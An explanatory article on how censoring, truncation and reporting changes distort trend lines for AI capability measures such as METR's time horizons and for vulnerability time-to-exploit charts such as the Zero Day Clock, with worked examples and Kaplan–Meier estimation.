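# Selection effects and right-censoring in AI capability and incident trend lines

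## How can data show an acceleration that did not happen?

An AI trend line is a curve fitted to dated observations. For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart from the AI testing organisation METR, plots each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) on which the model succeeds half the time, against its release date. The Zero Day Clock plots how long attackers take to exploit newly published software vulnerabilities, and incident databases count reported harms from AI by month or year. People read these charts to see whether progress or harm is speeding up.

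Charts of AI capabilities and incidents can include only what people have observed so far. This is often harmless, but under fairly common conditions it distorts the trend line. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, grew up around the same problem in medicine, where a study of how long patients live usually has to stop before all the patients have died. Epidemiologists face it in every outbreak, and much of the vocabulary below comes from these two fields.

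### The terms

An *event* is whatever the analyst times or counts, such as the first exploitation of a vulnerability or the first time an AI model solves a benchmark (a standard test). A *cohort* is all the items that started in the same period, such as every vulnerability published in January 2025. *Follow-up* is how long someone has observed an item since it started. For example, a benchmark released at the start of July 2026 has six months of follow-up at the end of 2026.

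*Right-censoring* means that an item is in the data but its event has not happened yet. If no model has solved that July benchmark, we know only that its lifetime exceeds six months. *Right truncation* means that an item enters the data only if its event happened before the analyst collected the data. A list of exploited vulnerabilities drawn up today omits those that attackers will first exploit next year.

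Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* that a censored observation stays in the dataset with its outcome partly known, whereas truncation removes the observation altogether. An analyst can count the unfinished cases in censored data, but can't tell from truncated data how many are missing. Analysts may drop unfinished cases just to tidy a dataset, but Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that doing so truncates the data.

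*Left truncation* affects the start of the record. Events from before recording began are missing, so early cohorts appear only through their late cases. A catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that opened in 2021 would miss a 2015 flaw that attackers first exploited within weeks, but include one they first exploited after seven years.

*Reporting delay* is the time between an event and its entry in a database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports. *Exposure* is the amount of use, or the number of items at risk, and dividing a count by it gives a rate. The natural measure of exposure for self-driving cars is miles driven. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, does not adjust its published crash counts for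 miles or for vehicles deployed, because the manufacturers hold that information. One company can therefore report more crashes than another simply because, as NHTSA notes, it runs more vehicles for many more miles.

The broadest term, *selection effect*, means a distortion that arises because an item's chance of being recorded depends on the quantity being measured. For example, METR takes the human time for most of its tasks from successful attempts only, so if slower people give up more often, these times will be too short.

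### Three events, worked by hand

Suppose every monthly cohort contains three vulnerabilities. Attackers first exploit one after 1 month, another after 10 and the last after 30, so the true average delay is 13.7 months for every cohort. At the end of December 2026, an analyst lists all the exploitations that have happened so far.

| Cohort (start of month) | Follow-up | Delays seen | Average delay seen | Events seen | Exploited within 6 months |
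|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 36 months | 1, 10, 30 | 13.7 months | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| January 2025 | 24 months | 1, 10 | 5.5 months | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| July 2026 | 6 months | 1 | 1 month | 1 | 1 of 3 |

Unfinished periods create a false speed-up in durations and a false slowdown in counts. Here, delays seem to have fallen from more than a year to a month, and the number of exploited vulnerabilities seems to have fallen by two thirds. An analyst who plotted the delays would wrongly conclude that attackers had become almost fourteen times faster, and one who plotted the counts from the same list would wrongly conclude that exploitation was dying out.

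The last column compares the cohorts fairly by using only their first six months, which all three have completed, and the trend disappears. In *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for medical prediction that a question about *n* years requires at least *n* years of possible follow-up after the most recent record. The July 2026 cohort therefore can't be used to study delays longer than six months.

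A late start to the record exaggerates the false acceleration. If the catalogue had opened only in January 2025, the January 2024 cohort would have lost its 1-month and 10-month cases, which attackers exploited in February and November 2024, leaving only the 30-month case. The cohort averages would then be 30, 5.5 and 1 months. Left truncation raises the oldest cohort's average and right truncation lowers the newest cohort's, so both make the decline look steeper.

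Sorting the cases by the date of the event instead of the date of publication doesn't help either. The data for each month's exploitations are then complete, but the mix of short and long delays depends on how many vulnerabilities were published 1, 10 and 30 months earlier. If publication is steady, the average delay among this month's exploitations is 13.7 months. If publication has been doubling every year for a long time, recent vulnerabilities outnumber old ones and the average is about 7 months, even though no attacker has sped up. Charniga and colleagues call this distortion *dynamical bias*. It produces a false trend whenever the growth rate changes.

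Epidemiologists have seen this problem in real data. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) considers a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could enter the sample only by dying within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only by dying within 5. The later group will show a shorter average time to death even if the disease progresses at the same pace in both.

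The error can be large. Overton and colleagues, in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, estimated the incubation period of COVID-19 from 65 Wuhan cases available on 20 January 2020. The uncorrected mean was 3.49 days. Correcting for truncation raised it to 4.69 days, and a later sample of 162 cases gave a corrected mean of 4.84 days, which is some reassurance that the correction was about right. Charniga and colleagues report that the uncorrected estimate implied a 10-day quarantine would cover 99% of cases, while the corrected estimate implied 14 days. They add that in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the estimated mean can be up to 50% too low.

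Growth makes truncation worse because a larger share of cases is recent. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* warns that late in an outbreak the bias may be negligible for the whole sample but still matter for an analysis that uses time as a predictor, because it affects the recent cases. This warning applies directly to trend charts.

### Where false trends come from

Three sources account for most false trends: conditioning on observed events, incomplete recent windows, and changes in who records and how hard they look.

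Conditioning on observed events means averaging only over items whose event has been observed. For example, the average lifetime of solved benchmarks leaves out every benchmark that is still unsolved. This makes the average too short, but it doesn't necessarily create a trend. In the worked example, an analyst who cut off every cohort at six months and averaged the observed delays would get 1 month for each cohort, which is far too short but shows no acceleration.

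The trend line tilts because recent windows are incomplete. Newer cohorts have had less time for their events to happen, and some events that did happen may not have been reported yet. With a mean reporting delay of 170 days, the latest quarter's count of self-driving incidents will probably be too low.

Changes in recording can raise or lower a count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates a raw incident count into exposure, harm per unit of exposure, and the share of harms that someone reports, which in effect are multiplied together. If use doubles and the reported share rises by half, the count triples even though harm per unit of exposure stays the same. Reporting can change for mundane reasons, such as new equipment. NHTSA found that some companies supply fuller crash data more quickly because their vehicles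 carry telematics, equipment that transmits data from the car. A fleet that installed telematics could therefore show more crashes even if the actual number had not risen.

Bias distorts a growth rate when it changes over time. A database that catches a tenth of all incidents every year still gives the right growth rate, even though its count is far too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute counts. A trend can also contain both a real change and an artefact. As a control, Xu and colleagues include a case where the risk itself shifts with calendar time, because a good correction should remove the effect of unequal follow-up without removing a true shift.

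### Reading a doubling time

Many AI trends take the form of a *doubling time*, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. On a logarithmic scale equal vertical steps stand for equal multiplications, so steady doubling makes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted such a line to METR's time horizons by ordinary least squares, the method that minimises the squared vertical distances between points and line:

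log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

With natural logarithms and dates in days, a slope of β gives a doubling time of 0.693/β. The estimated doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The endpoints alone give a rough check. GPT-2, from early 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300 in a little over six years. That is between eleven and twelve doublings, or about one every 193 days. This figure is shorter than the estimate partly because o3 lies above the fitted line.

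Points near the ends of such a line affect its slope the most, because a point's effect on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date. If five models released a year apart have horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, the doubling time is 12 months. If the last model's horizon is really 32 minutes, the fitted doubling time drops to 10 months. Doubling the middle model's horizon instead raises the whole line without changing its slope.

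In this example, the first point has as much leverage as the last, and an isolated early model can have more. But the points for old models mostly don't change, while each release adds a new point at the right-hand edge. Analysts who suspect a recent speed-up also tend to refit the line without the early models, which gives the newest ones even more weight. A line fitted to only the last three models in the example, with the final horizon at 32 minutes, gives a doubling time of 8 months.

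METR's own figures depend on the starting date in this way. After revising its tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. This pattern could well reflect a real acceleration, but some of the steepness came with the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR considers the revised tasks an improvement, so the steeper line may be more accurate.

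The newest points also tend to be the least certain. The revised horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that the strongest model is closest to the end of the task suite, where estimates depend more on modelling assumptions and less on data. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the mistake had made the trend look steeper. Other errors mainly shift the whole line up or down. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed human attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities as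 both improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

Small differences in slope become large differences in forecasts. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) takes about six and a half doublings, which would end in December 2028 at 207 days per doubling and in August 2027 at 131. The choice of curve adds to the spread. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit the data equally well but disagree strongly about the future. Policy proposals quickly follow such estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace the best human researchers to 2027, chiefly because of one METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing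 of frontier development. Governments and companies may take emergency measures too early and trust the next warning less if an apparent acceleration is false, while safeguards planned for 2029 would arrive after the systems they were meant for if a real one is hidden or dismissed as an artefact.

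## Are software vulnerabilities being exploited faster?

Attackers probably exploit newly published software vulnerabilities sooner than they did in 2018. But the best-known chart of this trend greatly exaggerates the change, and counts from 2024 to mid-2026 show no clear further speed-up.

The chart is from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig and signed by many prominent security experts. It puts the median time from publication to first exploitation at 771 days for vulnerabilities from 2018 and 0 days for those from 2026. Most of its data come from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck analysed its own data in July 2026 and found about as many quick exploitations as in 2024 and 2025.

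### How the Clock arrives at its figures

A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a *known exploited vulnerability* is one for which a catalogue holds evidence of use in real attacks. The Clock includes only the second kind, about 3,500 of the 235,000 CVEs published since 2018. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, which sets out the method below the list of supporters, gives this formula:

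time to exploit = date of first exploitation signal − date of publication in the NVD

The NVD is the US government's National Vulnerability Database. A negative result means the first sign of exploitation came before the NVD published the entry.

VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which draws on decoy servers, scanning data and vendors' advisories, supplies 74% of the exploitation dates. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue supplies 7%. The other 19% come from VulnCheck's collection of public exploit code, which the Clock uses as a stand-in for evidence of exploitation when the catalogues have no early date for an older vulnerability.

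The Clock assigns each case to the year in its CVE number, drops delays below −180 days and records a delay of 0 when both dates are the same. Its mean leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of delays. The first five columns below come from Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, and the last column is the number of cases multiplied by the share.

| CVE year | Cases | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) | Exploited by publication day | Number exploited by publication day |
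|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 52 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 65 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 83 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 151 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 153 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 212 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 298 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% | 261 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% | 30 |

The Clock calls a vulnerability a *zero-day* if it was exploited on or before the day it was published. Security researchers usually use the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them or has a fix.

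The Clock also projects when the delay will shrink to an hour and then to a minute. An earlier version of Zero Day Clock's method fitted an exponential curve to the yearly medians by least squares:

median time to exploit = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))

The Zero Day Clock projected that the time to exploit a vulnerability would fall to one minute in 2028, according to *Zero Day Clock*, a critical review on jericho.blog. In September 2026, the venture capital firm a16z published a chart using the Clock's data that moved the projected year to 2027, according to *1 minute*, a blog post by the security company Strike.

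Such a curve is very sensitive to its latest points, which come from the youngest and least complete cohorts. A curve through the medians for 2018 and 2022 (771 and 68 days) reaches one minute in about 2041, while one through the medians for 2018 and 2024 (771 days and half a day) reaches it in 2029. Nobody could confirm a one-minute delay from these data, because both catalogues record exploitation only by date.

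Strike adds that the Clock revised its method after a16z's chart appeared, and that its latest readings show a considerably lower percentage. The post gives neither the new figure nor any detail of the change, so this revision remains unconfirmed. The Clock's own pages do show an earlier revision. The Clock used to treat the appearance of exploit code on the code-sharing site GitHub as the end of the delay, and it counted negative delays as 0 in its medians. It now includes a vulnerability only if there is evidence of real attacks, and it keeps negative delays. The figures for completed years have also changed. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* quoted medians of 84 days for 2021 and 4 hours for 2024, while the table has 68 days and half a day. Both versions are based on 3,515 cases.

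### Slow cases in the old cohorts, fast cases in the new

The Clock's series starts in 2018, but CISA opened its catalogue only in November 2021, and VulnCheck dates from the same year. The Clock treats the date CISA added a vulnerability as the date it was exploited. If attackers first exploited a flaw in December 2018, within days of its publication, and CISA's entry is the only evidence, the Clock will show a delay of almost three years. A catalogue that starts late can therefore make early exploitations look late, as well as missing some of them, as in ordinary left truncation.

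VulnCheck reduces the bias by looking for the earliest evidence of exploitation, but few people were systematically recording attacks in 2018. Using the dates of public exploit code also reduces it, because they give some old vulnerabilities an earlier date than the catalogues do. However, these dates record when code was published, which can be long before or after the first attack. If the Clock uses them only for CVEs from before 2022, as its guide describes, they make up nearly half of the dates in those four cohorts (about 670 of 1,413). The trend line would then mix exploit publication with attacks in its early years and track only attacks after that.

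The 2026 cohort can contain only vulnerabilities that were exploited quickly. An audit confirmed the table on 11 May 2026, when even a vulnerability published on 1 January had been followed for only 130 days. A delay as long as the 2018 median could not appear in this cohort before February 2028. The 68% share is also imprecise because it is based on only 44 cases, and its 95% interval is roughly 53–80%.

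Zero Day Clock acknowledges that incomplete observation biases its figures for 2025 and 2026 downward. Because the data leave out vulnerabilities that have not yet been exploited, the problem is right truncation, although Zero Day Clock calls it right-censoring.

The audit checked that the counts, medians and zero-day shares follow from the stated sources and rules, and that the projection fits the medians closely. These checks are useful, but they don't address either bias, because repeating the same calculation on the same truncated data gives the same biased answer.

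The Clock's "exploit survival curve" includes only vulnerabilities that had already been exploited, so it had to reach zero by the end of follow-up. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* took it to mean that no vulnerability from 2026 stays unexploited for more than six weeks, compared with about 24% of those from 2025. A survival curve for all published vulnerabilities would stay above 98%, because about 98.5% have no confirmed exploitation. Analysts usually draw such a curve by Kaplan–Meier estimation, which includes vulnerabilities that have not yet been exploited.

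### Which dates count?

The review on jericho.blog likes the idea of the Clock but concludes that its chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else". The blog's author works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with VulnCheck's, and concedes that the skew is almost impossible to prove without the raw data. The late start of the catalogues is one of the main complaints. (The review dates CISA's catalogue to October 2022, almost a year after the launch date that the Clock gives, but either date comes years after 2018.)

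Another complaint is that the Clock measures the delay from the NVD's publication date, which is often later than the day the vulnerability became public. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw on Monday, attackers exploit it on Thursday and the NVD publishes its entry the following Monday. The Clock records a delay of −4 days and counts the flaw as a zero-day, even though attackers exploited it three days after the vendor announced it.

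This may be one reason zero-day counts differ so widely between databases. For 2024, the Clock showed 320 when the review appeared, while VulnDB had 89, even though VulnDB lists more exploited vulnerabilities overall (6,810 to VulnCheck's 4,621). Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days for 2025 and says the annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. These counts use narrower definitions, and each depends on what its compilers can detect. Still, the Clock's zero-days can't all be zero-days in the usual sense.

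The review also objects that the site gave two definitions of time to exploit, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with the availability of an exploit. The Clock's current text consistently uses the first, but its data still include the old exploit-code dates.

### Can missing data make an average negative?

The Clock's mean for 2026 fell below zero during the summer. IT Brief UK reported a mean of −8 hours on 23 July, and *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) reported −23 hours a month later. Gerlach, whose company StackHawk sells security testing, accepts that recent averages are too low because slow cases are missing. But he argues this bias can only pull an average towards zero and "cannot manufacture a negative one".

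Gerlach is right that attackers must have exploited some vulnerabilities before publication. But an average also includes vulnerabilities exploited later, and truncation removes only those, so it can turn a positive average into a negative one.

It helps to start without any zero-days. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution, in which the *hazard*, the rate of first exploitation among vulnerabilities that attackers haven't yet exploited, stays constant. Call the true mean delay μ and the follow-up T. The average among the cases seen so far is

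mean observed delay = μ − T / (e^(T/μ) − 1)

If the true mean is 24 months, the observed mean is 22.2 months after eight years of follow-up and only 2.9 months after half a year.

Now suppose that, of every 100 vulnerabilities attackers will eventually exploit, they exploit 25 exactly 30 days before disclosure, while the other 75 follow the same exponential distribution. Attackers behave the same way in every cohort.

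| Follow-up | Mean observed delay, exponential cases only | Zero-day share in the mixture | Mean observed delay in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 months | 22.2 months | 25% | 497 days |
| 48 months | 16.5 months | 28% | 354 days |
| 24 months | 10.0 months | 35% | 190 days |
| 12 months | 5.5 months | 46% | 77 days |
| 6 months | 2.9 months | 60% | 17 days |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 74% | −10.5 days |

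After three months, only about 9 of the 75 later exploitations have happened, but all 25 zero-days are already in the data. Zero-days make up 74% of observed cases, and the observed mean delay is about −10 days, while the cohort's true mean is about 540 days. The observed mean turns positive soon after the fourth month, so Gerlach's prediction that it will stay negative as more of the year's data arrive doesn't follow either.

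He also points out that the Clock trims its mean so that a few dramatic zero-days can't drag it down. In this example, trimming makes matters worse because leaving out the lowest and highest 5% removes some of the few long delays, which lowers the three-month mean to about −15 days. A negative trimmed mean shows that most of the *observed* cases came early, but truncation produces this same pattern.

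The example shows that a negative mean is possible without any acceleration, but it doesn't show that the Clock's whole decline is false. Vulnerabilities from mid-2023 had about 34 months of follow-up at the time of the audit. After that long, the example gives a zero-day share of 31%, while the Clock's figure for 2023 is 42%. Late-starting catalogues can't easily explain the higher share, since both catalogues were running by then. Faster attackers could explain it, as could a change in the kinds of software the catalogues cover.

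The Clock's mean for 2026 also moved unexpectedly, falling from 2.4 days in the audited table to −23 hours in August. It should have risen as the cohort aged and its slower cases arrived. New vulnerabilities kept joining the cohort with almost no follow-up time, which would slow the rise but wouldn't normally reverse it. More zero-days, additions to the catalogues or another change of method might have caused the fall, since the cohort started from only 44 cases and a small number of changes could shift its mean.

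### Counting by publication date and by exploitation date

A *cohort analysis* groups vulnerabilities by when they became public, as the Clock does. A *calendar-period analysis* groups them by when attackers first exploited them, or when evidence of exploitation appeared. WithSecure's *Time to Next Exploit* prefers publication date because old flaws exploited this year reflect the security of past software more than that of current software. However, recent cohorts are unfinished. Calendar periods avoid this problem, but dynamical bias distorts them when the rate of publication changes.

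VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) includes both kinds of analysis. For the first, it sorts exploited vulnerabilities into half-year cohorts and counts those with evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication. The count was roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The chart shades the delay ranges that a cohort has not yet completed, to show which bars will grow. The 31-day count is a much fairer comparison than the Clock's because it gives each cohort the same window. The latest figure may still be slightly low, since vulnerabilities published in late June had barely completed their 31 days when the report came out in July.

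The same approach works on the Clock's own data. Every cohort has completed its publication day, so the number of vulnerabilities exploited by that day doesn't depend on later follow-up. This number, in the last column of the Clock's table, rises from 153 for 2022 to 298 for 2024, then falls to 261 for 2025, though some 2025 zero-days may still be missing because of reporting delay. Between the 2024 and 2025 cohorts, the Clock's mean fell from 53 to 21 days even though the number of its fastest cases also fell. VulnCheck's previous report, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* summarises it, also found that delays in 2025 followed much the same pattern as in 2024.

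Even the rise up to 2024 may be due in large part to a change in recording. Garrity found that the jump in exploited vulnerabilities that year closely matches rapid growth in cases involving plugins for WordPress, the website-building software. Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which specialise in WordPress security, had begun assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale. Attackers may well have been exploiting such flaws before, but the Clock's data includes only flaws with CVE numbers. In early 2026, Patchstack was still the first to report exploitation more often than any other source, in 70 of 495 cases.

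Garrity's calendar-period analysis covers the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them by publication day, down from 28.93% in 2025, yet the median delay also fell, from 120 to 80 days. The counts in VulnCheck's full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), help explain how both figures could fall. The report has a second set of counts, totalling 884, that appears to cover all of 2025.

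| Delay from publication to exploitation evidence | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (26%) | 92 (19%) |

The share exploited within 31 days hardly changed, at 38% and 39%. The median fell mainly because a smaller share of the vulnerabilities were more than two years old and a larger share were between a month and a year old.

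A surge of newly published CVEs could produce some of this. The first half of 2026 had 45% more published CVEs than the previous six months. If publication held steady for many years and then rose 45% for six months, the mixture in the example above would give a median delay of about 6 months among exploitations in those six months, down from about 10, even though attackers worked at the same speed. This resembles VulnCheck's fall from 120 to 80 days. But the surge would also raise the share exploited by publication day, from 25% to 31% in the example, whereas VulnCheck's share fell, so the surge can be only part of the explanation.

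VulnCheck has a commercial interest here. It sells data that customers use to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and such data are most valuable when the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grows quickly but attackers exploit only a few of them, which is roughly what the report found. But Garrity also signed the Clock, where he says that exploitation is accelerating, and he repeatedly warns in the report that it is too early to be sure.

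The report found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers discovered with AI's help. Garrity compares this with 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general and concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped so far. This reassuring comparison needs the same caution as the Clock's alarming findings. Many of the AI-discovered vulnerabilities are recent and attackers may yet exploit more of them, so the 1.3% can only rise. The 1.4% also doesn't track one group of vulnerabilities over time, because it divides newly exploited vulnerabilities of any age by the number of new CVEs.

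### Evidence from outside the catalogues

The best support for a long-term speed-up comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) gives Mandiant's figures for average time to exploit as 63 days in 2018–19, 44 in 2020–21, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets the last figure as exploitation before a patch was released, so that figure doesn't measure the same delay as the Clock's formula.

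Mandiant's averages also cover only exploited vulnerabilities, so they are probably too short. But Mandiant published each average fairly soon after the period it covers. If follow-up was similar each time, truncation shortened all the averages and can't explain why they fell. However, zero-days rose from 62% of Mandiant's exploited vulnerabilities in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023 (Breaker Rolfe, 2024). That change in the mix of cases would lower the average even if attacks on already patched flaws came no sooner.

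AI can't have caused most of this decline. Ezra and Zhang, who write for a16z, acknowledge that exploitation had overtaken patching before AI agents existed, because state groups and ransomware gangs were attacking internet-facing equipment before patches shipped.

Security companies disagree about how AI affected exploitation in 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter, with 71% of tracked exploitation in the first week. These figures cover only 43 severe vulnerabilities, all of them exploited, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a new flaw is to be attacked within a week. Rapid7's head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, said that AI had caused an explosion in discovery, but that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't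 materialized". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

There is much less doubt that AI can speed up exploit writing. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, their employer, on vulnerabilities that already had patches. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches, the first in under an hour and all 8 in about 12 hours. It also produced 8 for a set of 21 Windows patches, at an average of about $2,000 each. For comparison, Ezra and Zhang cite a 2017 RAND study in which professionals took a median of 22 days to build an exploit.

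This experiment avoids the Clock's main problem because the researchers chose the patches beforehand and gave every attempt the same budget. Failed attempts are counted, so newer models don't look faster merely because their slow cases are missing. Of two public models, Opus 4.5 could trigger the flaw for 2 Firefox patches and Opus 4.8 could do so for 11. However, these are laboratory results. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, and a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

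Ezra and Zhang describe a campaign that began on 31 August 2026, in which a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers through two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents first broke in less than four hours after they started work, and the campaign compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, repeats a developer's report that his agents could find an exploit from little more than a rumour of the flaw, before any patch was public.

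If AI is speeding up attacks on published vulnerabilities in general, the effect should appear first among those exploited within a few weeks. VulnCheck's counts show a possible sign of this. Cases exploited 1–31 days after publication averaged 40 per half-year in 2025 and rose to 75 in the first half of 2026, more than the growth in CVEs would explain. But cases exploited by publication day fell from 128 to 116 per half-year, and publishing a CVE entry a few days earlier can move a case out of this group, because an attack that would have come before publication then comes after it. VulnCheck has been working to get CVE numbers issued sooner and published 34 of the 495 entries itself.

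## How can delays be estimated when many have not ended?

Averaging only the finished delays ignores the unfinished ones, which have already lasted as long as they have been observed. Survival analysis uses this information by counting each item for the time it was observed. This works well when the data include the unfinished cases. If they are missing, as in the Zero Day Clock's list of exploited vulnerabilities, a second method recovers part of the answer, but recovering the rest requires extra assumptions.

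### The survival curve

The *survival function*, S(t), is the share of items whose event has not happened by time t. If T stands for the delay,

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard describes the same process one step at a time. In whole months, it is the probability of an event in month t for an item that has reached month t without one:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

An item gets past month 3 only by getting past months 1, 2 and 3 in turn, so survival is a product:

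S(3) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3))

With a hazard of 10% every month, for example, 73% of items get past month 3.

Because survival is a product, unfinished cases are useful. An item watched for only two months helps to estimate h(1) and h(2), while items watched for longer supply h(3). Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, turned this idea into what is now the standard estimator. At each time t_j when events happen, the analyst divides the number of events, d_j, by the number of items at risk, r_j. An item is at risk if it is still under observation and has not had its event just before t_j. The estimate is then

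S(t) = product of (1 − d_j / r_j) over all event times t_j up to t

Suppose an analyst follows ten items. Three have events, at months 1, 3 and 6. The other seven leave observation without an event: two at month 2, two at month 4 and three at month 12.

| Month | At risk | Events | Factor | Estimated share without an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.77 |
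| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.58 |

An estimated 42% of items have their event by month 6. Dividing three events by ten items gives 30%, which is too low because it counts the four items whose observation ended by month 4 as having reached month 6 without an event. Excluding those four gives three out of six, or 50%, which is too high because it leaves out the months in which they were observed without an event.

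*Kaplan–Meier Estimator*, an encyclopedia entry, describes another way to reach the same figure. Each item starts with a weight of 1. When an item leaves without an event, its weight is divided equally among the items still under observation. After month 2 the seven remaining items weigh 1.29 each, and after month 4 the four remaining items weigh 1.93 each. The three events therefore count for 1, 1.29 and 1.93 items, a total of 4.21 out of ten.

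The median of the three observed delays is 3 months, but the survival curve never falls to one half, so the best estimate is only that the true median exceeds 12 months. The method corrects the bias, but with only ten items even this estimate is uncertain. The 95% interval for the share with an event by month 6 runs from about 15% to 85%.

Means are even harder to estimate, because they can't be calculated until the curve reaches zero. In the encyclopedia entry's example, a Danish trial of liver cirrhosis, median survival was 4.3 years, but the mean could not be calculated because some patients outlived the follow-up, which lasted at most 13 years. Analysts can instead report the area under the curve up to a chosen time. For the ten items, this gives an average of 8.6 event-free months in the first 12. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors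 via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, applied this method to the time that machine-learning detectors take to notice a change in a data stream. Sampling error aside, both the area and the average of finished cases can only underestimate the true mean, and they proved that the area is at least as close to it.

Cyentia, a security research firm, tried these approaches on 1,000 vulnerabilities in companies' systems, of which 250 were still awaiting repair. The 750 repaired ones had taken a mean of 70 days and a median of 20. Counting the open ones as closed on the day they were last seen raised the mean to 108 days and the median to 24. The Kaplan–Meier curve showed about 36% still open after three months, but it gave no mean because the longest case was unfinished. The firm's main complaint about the usual averages is that they depend on how long someone has been collecting data.

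### Items that enter late

Left truncation needs only a small change. An item counts as at risk from the age when observation of it began, instead of from age zero.

In the example from the first section, each of the three cohorts contains vulnerabilities with delays of 1, 10 and 30 months, and the analyst looks at the data at the end of December 2026. Suppose a catalogue opened in January 2025 and began tracking every vulnerability that attackers had not yet exploited. By then the January 2024 cohort was 12 months old, and only its vulnerability with the 30-month delay was still unexploited.

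| Age | At risk | Events | Share without an event | Same, if late entry is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10 months | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 30 months | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

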